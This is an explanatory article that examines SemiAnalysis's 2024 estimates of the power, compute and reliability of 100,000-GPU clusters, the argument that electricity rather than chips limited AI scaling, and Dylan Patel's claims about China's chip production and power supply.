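# SemiAnalysis on 100,000-GPU clusters and electricity as a limit on AI scaling

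## What did SemiAnalysis say a 100,000-GPU cluster needs?

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the semiconductor and AI industries, from chipmaking machines to data centres. In 2024 its founder, Dylan Patel, and his co-authors argued that data centre space and electricity were limiting the largest AI training runs more than the supply of chips was. Much of that argument rests on an estimate of what a cluster of 100,000 H100s would consume. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip (or GPU) in 2023 and 2024. Patel and Nishball (2024) made the estimate that June in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, when OpenAI (with Microsoft), xAI and Meta were all competing to build clusters of that size.

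According to Patel's biography on the SemiAnalysis site, he started the firm alone and it has grown into a team since 2020. Its newsletter now has more than 318,000 subscribers, and it sells consulting and "industry models" to the largest cloud companies, hedge funds and government agencies. In *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026), Abram Brown of The Information describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing.

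In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (March 2024) explained how SemiAnalysis gathers its data. To estimate supply, they analysed more than 3,500 data centres in North America, forecast when those under construction would open, and followed notable sites by satellite. For other regions they used totals from another firm, Structure Research. To estimate demand, they tracked the supply chains for AI chips, estimated how many chips each big buyer would receive, and multiplied by the power each chip needs. Comparing the two shows who will run short. SemiAnalysis' current *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 6,000 sites and also draws on property records, building permits, utility filings and freedom-of-information requests.

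That product is an Excel workbook, which the firm sells separately from the newsletter. Patel and colleagues made the first half of the March report free and kept the second for subscribers. The free part of the June report ends just before the itemised costs of four network designs. An outsider can therefore check the published numbers against each other, against physics and against what other companies disclose, but not against the data behind them.

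### The cluster and its network

A training cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many small steps. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the weights and processes its own share of the data. At the end of each step, each chip has a set of proposed corrections to the weights, called gradients, and the chips must add all their gradients together before continuing. Otherwise the copies would develop different weights and no longer be one model.

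This scheme alone does not work for large models. Patel and Nishball estimate that the weights and optimiser state (the values that training tracks for each weight) of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model like GPT-4 can take up 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 135 chips. Labs therefore also split the model across chips. With tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of every layer. They exchange intermediate results so often that they need the fastest links available, so labs usually keep this within one eight-GPU server. With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds only some of the layers and passes its output to the next chip. Data parallelism moves the least data, so labs use it across the slowest and longest links.

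All this traffic makes distance expensive. The cheapest optical transceivers, the devices that send signals down a fibre, reach about 50 metres. Those that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and beyond that the price is at least ten times higher. So Patel and Nishball assumed a single campus of several buildings, with fast links inside each "island" of chips and slower ones between islands. Meta built its cluster that way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network across neighbouring buildings in which signals take 30 times as long to travel between two buildings as within one rack.

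So the chips have to sit close together, and whoever builds the cluster has to bring all of its electricity to one place.

### Power

Critical IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment, without cooling and other building loads. Patel and Nishball build their figure up from the chip. An H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of the server (processors, network cards, power supplies) adds about 575 watts per GPU, and storage, switches and other shared equipment add roughly 10% on top of that:

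(700 W + 575 W) × 1.10 ≈ 1,400 W per GPU, or 140 MW for 100,000 GPUs

They nonetheless put the total at about 150 MW, and in one passage at 155 MW, without explaining the difference. The March report had calculated almost the same power per chip by a different method. Patel and colleagues took Nvidia's reference design, which uses 11,112 watts per server including each server's share of storage, management and switching, and divided by eight to get 1,389 watts per chip, or 139 MW for 100,000 chips. The extra 10 MW or so in the June figure may come from rounding or from particular equipment. Patel and Nishball estimate that choosing Nvidia's Ethernet network over one with Broadcom switches adds 5 MW. Either way, the cluster needs about five times the 30 MW of El Capitan, which they describe as the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory.

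Patel and Nishball say the cluster would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $123.9 million at their price of $0.078 per kilowatt-hour. That is an average draw of 181 MW, well above the 150 MW of critical IT power, so the figure must include something beyond IT equipment, presumably cooling and electrical losses. They do not show the calculation in the free part of the report.

The usual way to add those loads is through PUE, or power usage effectiveness, which is all the power entering a data centre divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Patel and colleagues give 1.5 to 1.6 as typical for data centres that rent space to ordinary companies, and say that most designs for AI aim below 1.3. (They also call the measure flawed, because the fans inside a server count as computing equipment.) If the cluster ran at its full 150 MW every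 hour of the year, a PUE of 1.21 would produce the June figure. That PUE is reasonable, but running at full power all year is less so, and Patel and colleagues did not assume it in their March report. They assumed there that the equipment drew 80% of its capacity on average, with a PUE of 1.25. The two factors cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so on the March method a 150 MW cluster would take an average of 150 MW from the grid.

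Measurements favour the March method. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained a version of the Llama 2 language model. The server's median draw was 7.92 kilowatts with the GPUs 93% busy, and even a stress test that loaded every processor at once peaked at 8.48 kilowatts. Nvidia rates the server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, the figure Patel and colleagues had used in March as the expected average. One server is weak evidence about a cluster of 100,000 chips, but Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy Estimation*, added benchmark runs that included training across many servers and got similar results, with demanding workloads averaging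 no more than 76% of the rating.

| Basis for 100,000 H100s | Average draw | Energy per year | Cost at $0.078/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| June report as published | 181 MW | 1.59 TWh | $124 million |
| 150 MW, with the March report's 80% load and PUE of 1.25 | 150 MW | 1.31 TWh | $102 million |
| Measured server draw plus 10%, with a PUE of 1.25 | 136 MW | 1.19 TWh | $93 million |

The June energy figure is therefore probably a fifth to a third too high. This matters less for the 150 MW of capacity, because operators generally size wiring and cooling for the manufacturer's maximum rather than actual consumption, since too little power does more harm than too much. Still, 150 MW leaves some room to spare. Latif and colleagues concluded that Brookhaven's racks, designed for five such servers, could take a sixth and keep their safety margin. If every server drew the stress-test peak, with the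 same 10% allowance for shared equipment, 150 MW would run nearly 129,000 H100s.

The load is also unsteady, which an average doesn't show. Because the chips work in step, they can all stop at once to save their progress or wait for data. Meta's engineers reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that such pauses could instantly change the data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts in a run on about 16,000 GPUs.

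Electricity is a minor expense for such a cluster. Patel and Nishball put the servers at more than $4 billion, and even their high estimate of the annual power bill is about 3% of that. A company that can afford the chips can afford to run them, but Patel saw a problem in finding a site where that much power was available.

### Compute

GPT-4 is a point of comparison for what a 150 MW cluster could do. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. OpenAI did not disclose the figure for GPT-4 when it released the model, but Patel and Nishball estimate that training took 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They say it ran on about 20,000 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chip, for 90 to 100 days.

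A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 198 exaFLOP per second, an exaFLOP being 10¹⁸ operations. No cluster sustains its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data, for slower chips and for repairs. The share of peak speed that goes into training the model is its utilisation, which engineers abbreviate as MFU. Patel and Nishball say labs were reaching as much as 35% on very large models in the number format that the 198 exaFLOP figure assumes. That leaves 69 exaFLOP per second of useful work, from which their other two results follow:

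- 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 6.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second ≈ 310,000 seconds, or 3.6 days, to repeat GPT-4's training. They round this up to four days.
- 6.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second × 100 days ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 28 times GPT-4's training compute.

In sixteen-bit arithmetic, the 100,000-GPU cluster's peak speed is about 16 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4. Patel and Nishball call it a "31.5x increase", which is the ratio of 198 to 6.28 exaFLOP per second. That ratio compares the new cluster's peak in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, with the older cluster's peak in BF16, which uses sixteen. Halving the bits doubles the H100's speed but reduces precision. Patel and Nishball also give the new cluster's sixteen-bit peak as 99 exaFLOP per second, and dividing that by 6.28 gives the gain of about 16 times.

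The larger ratio applies to a lab that can train in FP8 without harming its model. The A100 has no FP8 mode, so such a lab gets an extra factor of two from the newer chip, though part of the gain then comes from a change in method. If a lab stays with sixteen bits, at the 40% utilisation that Patel and Nishball give for that format, repeating GPT-4 takes a little over six days, and 100 days of training yields 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁶.

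### Failures

Patel and Nishball treated reliability as an obstacle separate from power. The chips work in step, so one failure can halt all of them, and a cluster of this size has an enormous number of parts. Their example is the network link that joins each GPU to its first switch. If each link fails on average once in five years, the first failure among 100,000 links comes after an average of 26.28 minutes. If pairs of GPUs share a link, there are half as many links to fail, and the average rises to 42 minutes even if each link fails once in four years.

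The five-year figure was an illustration, but the result is close to what Meta has seen. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) studied 11 months of records from two of Meta's A100 clusters and found that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. They projected 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours at 131,072, which works out to 18 minutes at 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues also report 18 minutes, based on production data.

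Patel and Nishball were about right on how often such a cluster would fail, but probably wrong to single out network links as the cause. In a Meta job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced only 5.3% of interruptions to network switches and cables, compared with 22.9% to faults in the GPUs' memory and 18% to faults in the devices that connect components inside a server. Network faults can be mistaken for other problems, and Kokolis and colleagues did find links among the leading causes of failure in Meta's older clusters, though mostly because of a few bad machines in the summer of 2024.

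The usual protection is to save the model's state every so often and, after a failure, restart every chip from the last save. With a save every 100 steps and two seconds per step, Patel and Nishball calculated that one failure can destroy up to 229 GPU-days of work. They warned that a 100,000-GPU cluster relying on this method would spend more time restarting than training. Salpekar and colleagues later reported that full restarts stalled the cluster for 10 minutes out of every 18, leaving 44% of the time for training.

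Patel and Nishball recommend having a spare server copy the lost state directly from the memory of other chips that hold the same data, which takes about 1.6 seconds and loses at most one training step. Salpekar and colleagues combined such copying with a scheme that lets unaffected groups of chips keep training in the meantime, and raised the productive share from 44% to 80%.

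## Why did Dylan Patel think power would hold clusters back, and how was the claim repeated?

Patel's argument was about how quickly anyone could bring a large amount of electricity to one place. He and his co-authors developed it in three SemiAnalysis reports in March, June and September 2024. In October he repeated it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The other guest was Jon Y, who covers semiconductors on the YouTube channel Asianometry.

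### Why sites were scarce

Patel and colleagues put the claim in their March report's subtitle, "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips". Their rule of thumb was that every rack in a cluster should be within 30 metres of the network core, so a lab can't spread the chips across spare space around the country.

Most of the space for rent was unsuitable anyway, because a typical data centre that leases space could supply only about 12 kilowatts per rack, barely enough for one eight-GPU H100 server. Some operators left whole rows of racks empty so that the racks in use could have twice the power. Patel and colleagues attribute about 90% of the costs of such data centres to power and 10% to physical space. By a shortage of data centre capacity, they mostly mean a shortage of power and cooling. Old buildings are hard to upgrade because they may have no room for more generators and transformers or for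 the pipes that liquid cooling needs. Meta stopped work on several planned data centres and redesigned them for AI.

Patel and colleagues forecast that the world's data centres would need 96 GW of critical IT power in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, and that AI would use about 40 GW of the 2026 total. Capacity had been growing by 12% to 15% a year and would have to grow by 25% a year to meet that demand.

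By June, Patel and Nishball wrote that no single building could take a new 150 MW deployment, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s needed a campus. *Multi-Datacenter Training*, the September report (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024), describes a Google campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, with close to 300 MW of IT capacity, though ordinary computing uses much of it. Patel and Nishball were also tracking more than 15 construction projects that would be large enough for such a cluster. A single site could therefore supply 150 MW in 2024, but a company that had not planned for it years earlier would struggle to find that much capacity vacant.

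Supplying more power was slow because of the equipment needed between the power plant and the data centre. On the podcast, Patel said that American electricity demand had been flat or slightly falling for years, which had weakened the companies that make substations and transformers. If customers suddenly asked for three times as much equipment, those companies might manage 50% more in the first year. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in August 2024, gives typical delays of up to two years for a new transformer, about five years in the queue to connect a new power plant to the grid, and about ten years for a transmission line.

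Patel's favourite example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In June, Patel and Nishball reported that it was converting an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, because it lacked other options. Patel later said xAI took as much power as it could from the grid, tapped the gas line to a power plant two miles away, parked 14 truck-mounted gas generators outside and added Tesla batteries. (Engineers call electricity from a data centre's own generators behind-the-meter power, because it doesn't pass through the public grid.) By October the site was running 100,000 GPUs.

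Memphis is good evidence that ready sites were scarce, since a buyer would be unlikely to convert a factory if a suitable data centre were available. It is also evidence that a determined buyer could get round the shortage quickly. Patel thought the largest technology companies were less free to do this because of their environmental commitments. Some of them worked through partners that were converting cryptocurrency mines, which already had power. One such site in Texas had a 300 MW gas plant, but Patel put its PUE at 1.5 to 1.6, so only 180 to 200 MW would reach the chips.

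### Price and availability

Patel estimated that servers make up about 80% of the lifetime cost of an H100 cluster, including financing, and that the data centre and power account for roughly 10% each. He concluded that the price of power was "kind of irrelevant" compared with the ability to get it.

The June figures support Patel's split. He didn't say how long he expected a cluster to last, but over four years a power bill of $124 million a year comes to 12.4% of the servers' $4 billion cost, close to the 12.5% given by his ratio of 10 to 80. The June bill is probably too high, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

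Waiting for power costs a lab far more than the electricity itself. If the servers lose their value evenly over four years, they lose about $83 million a month, while electricity costs about $10 million a month. A lab that paid double for its power for all four years would spend an extra $496 million, about what it would lose by leaving finished servers idle for six months. When the host asked whether a lab could run its cluster on solar power only in daylight, Patel rejected the idea for the same reason, because the chips are too expensive to switch off for eight hours a day.

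Patel's emphasis changed between March and October. In March, he and his colleagues put cheap electricity first in their list of what the industry needed, and warned that building in Europe or Asia could double or triple the power bill. In October, he dismissed the idea that high prices kept data centres out of those regions, and said the real obstacle was the difficulty of adding new generating capacity there. The numbers fit the later view better. At the average European industrial price in the March report, $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, the 100,000-GPU cluster would cost about $160 million a year more to power than in the June estimate, which is 4% of the price of the servers.

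### A local shortage that suppliers could fix

Patel qualified the claim in several ways, first by saying that the shortage was local. Data centres used 4% to 5% of American electricity, and Patel called power "not that crazy on a national basis"; the difficulty was delivering it to a particular place. Even the high June estimate for the cluster, an average of 181 MW, is about 0.04% of the 477 GW that the United States generated on average in 2023.

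Patel and his co-authors had been just as dismissive of national or global alarm in March. Some commentators were repeating an old worst-case projection that data centres would use 24% of the world's electricity by 2030, but they expected 4.5%. They also corrected Musk, who had said that AI computing capacity was growing tenfold every six months and that within a year there would be too little electricity for the chips. They agreed with him that physical infrastructure was a limit, but their data showed capacity growing by 50% to 60% a quarter, or a little more than doubling every six months.

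Patel also expected the shortage to ease. He said suppliers could expand production substantially in six months to three years once they believed the demand was real. This is more optimistic than Epoch AI's figures for grid connections and transmission lines, which depend on permits and politics as well as factories. His timeline is more plausible for equipment such as transformers.

Patel also thought the bottleneck would keep changing. In 2023 it had been advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. His list for 2025 and 2026 included data centres, substations, generators, batteries and cooling equipment, and he expected chip factories to become a constraint in 2026 or 2027. He thought relieving one shortage might allow only 10% or 20% more growth before another limited it.

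This also explains how Patel could say that chips were not the near-term limit while labs were still competing to buy them. Nvidia had made nearly 6 million chips of the H100's generation in two years, and the largest cluster used 100,000, or less than 2%. There were enough chips for a much larger cluster, but no site that could house them together. He still predicted that the largest cluster would have 300,000 to 500,000 newer GPUs in 2025, possibly over several sites, and that a single site would reach one gigawatt in 2026, provided that investors kept paying.

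### Training at several sites

If no single site has enough power, a lab can use multi-site training, in which several data centres joined by fibre train one model. Five 200 MW sites have as much power as a one-gigawatt campus, but each needs a much smaller grid connection. In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that training at a single site was "reaching a breaking point" and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several sites. Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra in more than one data centre. It had three sites around Council Bluffs about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away, which together would reach gigawatt scale by 2026.

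Light in fibre takes 43.2 milliseconds to travel from the American east coast to the west coast and back, not counting delay from equipment. That is far too long for tensor parallelism, but data parallelism needs only one exchange per step. If a step takes two seconds, as in Patel and Nishball's June example, 43 milliseconds adds about 2%. Patel and colleagues still thought the delay would be hard to overcome with standard methods. Epoch AI was less worried. It assumed two trips round an 11,000-kilometre loop at every step, or 110 milliseconds, and found that a 300-day run would still have time for 240 million updates to the model, more than enough for any run that the power supply would allow. That calculation leaves out the time the chips spend computing, so it shows that delay doesn't rule out cross-country training, but not that such training is efficient.

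The amount of data may be a bigger problem. Patel and colleagues thought such a system might train a model with 100 trillion parameters, for which one full exchange is 400 terabytes. They calculated that this would take 0.64 seconds at 5 petabits per second, a speed they considered realistic between campuses in one region. Between regions they assumed 1 petabit per second, at which the exchange would take 3.2 seconds, longer than the two-second step.

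Slow chips also delay training because all the chips work in step, so one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower. Patel and colleagues cite a run at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, in which utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down. The same loss on a million GPUs would be like leaving 250,000 of them idle. This happens within a single site too, but it gets worse as labs add chips, which is the purpose of multi-site training.

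Patel and colleagues proposed synchronising less often over longer distances. Chips on one campus would combine their corrections frequently, campuses in one region less often, and distant regions only occasionally. A smaller campus would process a smaller share of the data so that the others need not wait for it. In a more radical version, each site would train its own copy of the model and merge its changes into a shared one every few steps, but the copies could drift apart and the model could learn badly. Patel and colleagues admitted that nobody had solved merging for models as large as GPT-4, but expected OpenAI to find a way.

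By October, Patel believed that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across multiple sites. His evidence was indirect and consisted of fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion and permits to dig between particular data centres. When the host asked whether the loss of efficiency would be 20% or 50%, Patel replied that answering would take "the secrets". Without that figure, his argument had a large gap. If the loss is small, a power shortage at any one site hardly limits training, but if it is 50%, a lab needs twice as many chips and twice as much power for the same result.

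### What others took from SemiAnalysis

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, cites SemiAnalysis for the 1,400 watts that each H100 needs, which he rounded down to 1,000 for his own projections. It also cites SemiAnalysis, along with JP Morgan and others, for the size of the GPT-4 cluster, about 25,000 A100s. His main claim about electricity was that "power has become the binding constraint". He did not credit SemiAnalysis for this claim, and argued for it on the grounds that there was no spare capacity and that long-term contracts tied up existing supply.

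The essay already includes some of the conditions that Patel later set out on the podcast. Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that finding the power would be much easier if labs could spread training over 100 locations. He also thought the United States could solve the problem with natural gas, since efficient gas plants take about two years to build. But the shortage in his essay is no longer local, because he extended the growth of training clusters to about 2030 and arrived at a single cluster drawing 100 GW, more than 20% of American electricity production. The power per chip in that projection comes from SemiAnalysis' estimate for 100,000 H100s, but the estimate isn't evidence that anyone will build a cluster nearly 700 times as large.

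SemiAnalysis published the contrast between power and chips three months before Aschenbrenner did. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) nevertheless credits Aschenbrenner with the "power-not-chips" framing and says that it became the industry consensus.

Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis much more heavily, and thanked Patel in its acknowledgements. It used the firm's data to put critical IT power in North America at 24.6 GW at the end of 2023, of which 2.5 GW was for AI. Adding cooling and other overheads, based on SemiAnalysis' estimates of power usage effectiveness (PUE), brought the total to 36 GW. This was close to Epoch's own estimate of about 40 GW, which was based on electricity consumption.

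Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could gather for a single training run. If American data centre capacity grew by 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Other computing would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might control a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a full range of 2 to 45 GW. Epoch AI expected a single campus to reach only 1 to 5 GW.

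Epoch AI kept almost all of Patel's conditions. It treated one site and a network of sites as separate cases, and expected power companies to be able to expand with three to five years' notice. It concluded that power would probably be the first limit to bind, followed by chips, but that power "may be more malleable" than chip production. Even with both limits, it thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would be feasible by 2030. Readers who remember only that Epoch AI named power as the tightest constraint could easily miss how much scaling it expected power to allow. In a later article, *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, Epoch AI again identified large demand at a single location as the difficulty, and multi-site training as a possible way around it.

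Other people reached similar conclusions. Data Center Frontier's *DOE Study* (2024) covers preliminary work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government lab, where researchers expected local constraints but thought the grid could meet demand in the long run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest system could need 9 GW by 2030 and names power as the likely main constraint on further growth. In the press, Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training* quotes Patel's podcast remarks at length and keeps his uncertainty in the headline.

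### The "single state" post

A more dramatic claim also circulated in March 2024, when Kyle Corbitt, chief executive of the AI startup OpenPipe, described on X a conversation with an unnamed Microsoft engineer working on a cluster for GPT-6. The engineer had complained that GPUs in different regions were hard to link. When Corbitt asked why Microsoft didn't put them all in one place, the engineer replied that it could not put more than 100,000 H100s "in a single state without bringing down the power grid". The market research firm TrendForce repeated the story on 28 March in *AI Confronts an 'Energy Crisis'?* (2024).

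The number of chips is the same as in SemiAnalysis' June report, but the claim is different and did not come from Patel. Patel said it was hard to find a site with 150 MW available, whereas the engineer, according to Corbitt, said a whole state's grid would fail.

That is wrong if taken literally. Washington state uses about 92 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, by Aschenbrenner's figures, and even the high June estimate for the cluster is 1.7% of that. Data centres in Northern Virginia alone already had connections for 5 GW in 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 30 times what the cluster needs. By October, Patel was listing 100,000-GPU clusters in Memphis and, for OpenAI, in Arizona.

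The engineer may have been exaggerating a real problem, such as a utility being unable to connect so large a load where and when Microsoft wanted it. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, made the point more carefully and on the record that October. He said in Semafor's *Microsoft Azure CTO* that data centres would soon reach a size limit, partly because of the ageing grid, and that companies would have to connect several of them to train future models. By then the concern was single data centres drawing several gigawatts, many times the power of 100,000 H100s.

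## What did Patel and Jon Y say about China's chips and power, and has it held up?

Patel thought China had plenty of electricity and construction capacity but too few advanced chips, the opposite of the problem in the United States. On the October 2024 podcast, he guessed that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months, near the Three Gorges Dam or in many other places. Cryptocurrency miners around the dam had once used an estimated 10 GW. He added that China could easily hide such a site, for example by replacing an aluminium smelter that drew more than 5 GW. The host asked whether chips were then the only way to control Chinese AI, and Patel agreed that power and data centres did not restrict China at all.

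### One cluster for the whole country

Patel estimated that more than a million Nvidia chips a year still reached China. Most were H20s, a model with reduced performance that American export controls allowed. China also had about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, Huawei's main AI chip, and Patel expected more than a million the following year. But these chips were spread across many companies, and none was known to have a cluster of 100,000. Patel said that if the government put them all in one place, China could match any single American lab in 2025 or 2026. He thought China could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026 using foreign chips alone.

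The arithmetic is sound, at least for peak speeds. Patel put the 910B at about 400 teraFLOP per second, so 600,000 of them would reach 240 exaFLOP per second, 2.4 times the sixteen-bit peak of 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation they would perform 10²⁷ operations in 120 days. His suggestion that China might reach 10³⁰ FLOP before the United States, because it could more easily build a 10 GW data centre, is much harder to justify. If SemiAnalysis' 150 MW cluster of H100s were scaled up to 10 GW, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 4% of 10³⁰.

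Jon Y doubted that centralising was wise, because one giant project would attract sabotage and a bureaucrat preoccupied with politics could become a single point of failure. Patel accepted that there was a trade-off, since a single cluster can train a larger model but competing labs try more ideas.

Patel and Jon Y also approached export controls differently. Patel said the limits on chip sales were working "quite effectively", because smugglers could move only small quantities. He was much more critical of the limits on chipmaking equipment. China had recently provided about 48% of the revenue of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The United States had restricted particular sites of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but not the whole company. According to Patel, SMIC was importing machines to Beijing,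 supposedly to make older chips, and using them to make advanced ones.

Jon Y thought it was "basically impossible" to stop China's chip industry from progressing. He also didn't think lithography was the crucial part, because he expected other techniques to develop and make up for the missing machines.

### A million chips a month

To estimate what China could make itself, Patel started with silicon wafers, the discs on which a factory prints many copies of a chip. SMIC's Shanghai site had enough lithography machines to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, the generation of manufacturing that SMIC used for Huawei's AI chips. It also made older chips there, so he thought its real 7-nanometre capacity was 25,000 to 35,000. He assumed 50 to 80 good chips per wafer:

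- 25,000 wafers × 50 chips = 1.25 million chips a month
- 35,000 wafers × 80 chips = 2.8 million chips a month
- 60,000 wafers × 80 chips = 4.8 million chips a month

Even the lowest result is 15 million chips a year, 25 times the number of 910Bs that Patel thought China had.

The assumed 80 good chips per wafer is probably too high. Epoch AI estimates that each die, or piece of processor silicon, in the later Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres. Only about 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so every one would have to work, and Patel called SMIC's yield bad. At a 40% yield, each wafer would have 32 good dies, and 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month would produce 0.8 to 1.1 million good dies.

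The 40% comes from an example Jon Y used to explain why yields are low. He said that if a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 98% to 99% of the time, 40% of the chips will work. He was right that the losses multiply, but even at 99% only about one chip in 23,000 would work (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). A 40% yield needs about 99.9% success at every step. Patel then underestimated the yield in his own example. He said that even "six sigma" quality would give a terrible yield after 10,000 steps, but by the usual definition (3.4 defects per million) the yield would be about 97%.

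Even with a realistic yield, a million chips a month is an upper limit, because it assumes that SMIC uses every 7-nanometre wafer for AI chips. Patel said most of those wafers went into Huawei phones. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that phone processors are smaller, so fewer have defects and they make better business sense for SMIC. The calculation also leaves out memory and packaging. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, and a packaging plant must join it to the processor. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines, but they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 finished chips in 2025.

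### Foreign dies and scarce memory

Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (April 2025) that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, rather than SMIC, had made the vast majority of the dies in Huawei's AI chips. Huawei had got round sanctions and obtained 2.9 million dies by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

Huawei's memory was foreign too. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month between when the US announced export controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Some HBM kept arriving afterwards, attached to cheap processors with weak solder so that the buyer could remove it.

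By September 2025, they thought HBM was a tighter limit than SMIC's wafers. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had unlimited HBM.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues dismissed a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Some of the difference may come from the stockpiled TSMC dies, which an estimate of China's own manufacturing capacity would leave out.

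| Estimate of Ascend output | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, October 2024 | about 600,000 | more than 1 million | – |
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | – | 200,000 at most | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Patel's podcast figures were therefore somewhat high as a count of chips. But 653,000 of the 805,000 chips expected for 2025 were 910Cs, which contain two dies each, so the expected number of dies was nearly 1.5 million.

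The fall that SemiAnalysis predicted for 2026 did not happen. Epoch AI estimates that half of that year's 1.5 million chips are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. About 510,000 more use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 rely on Chinese HBM, which is close to what Patel and colleagues had forecast. They were right about the HBM shortage, but they had thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used it in a chip for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's input and memory speed matters less.

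This is the kind of workaround that Jon Y expected, but it has not made up for the controls. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 2026 chips add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by peak speed. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Lithography also matters more than Jon Y suggested. Only ASML makes machines for EUV, the most advanced form, and China can't buy them. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least 2030, with about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuitry, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

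### What China built with its power

Huawei could use China's electricity to make up for weaker chips, up to a point. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system. Patel and colleagues found that it had almost twice the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used 4.1 times the power. They thought this was a reasonable trade for China, which they described as having "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Since 2011, they noted, China had added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has.

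Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of the largest Chinese sites, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips it could have installed, and estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

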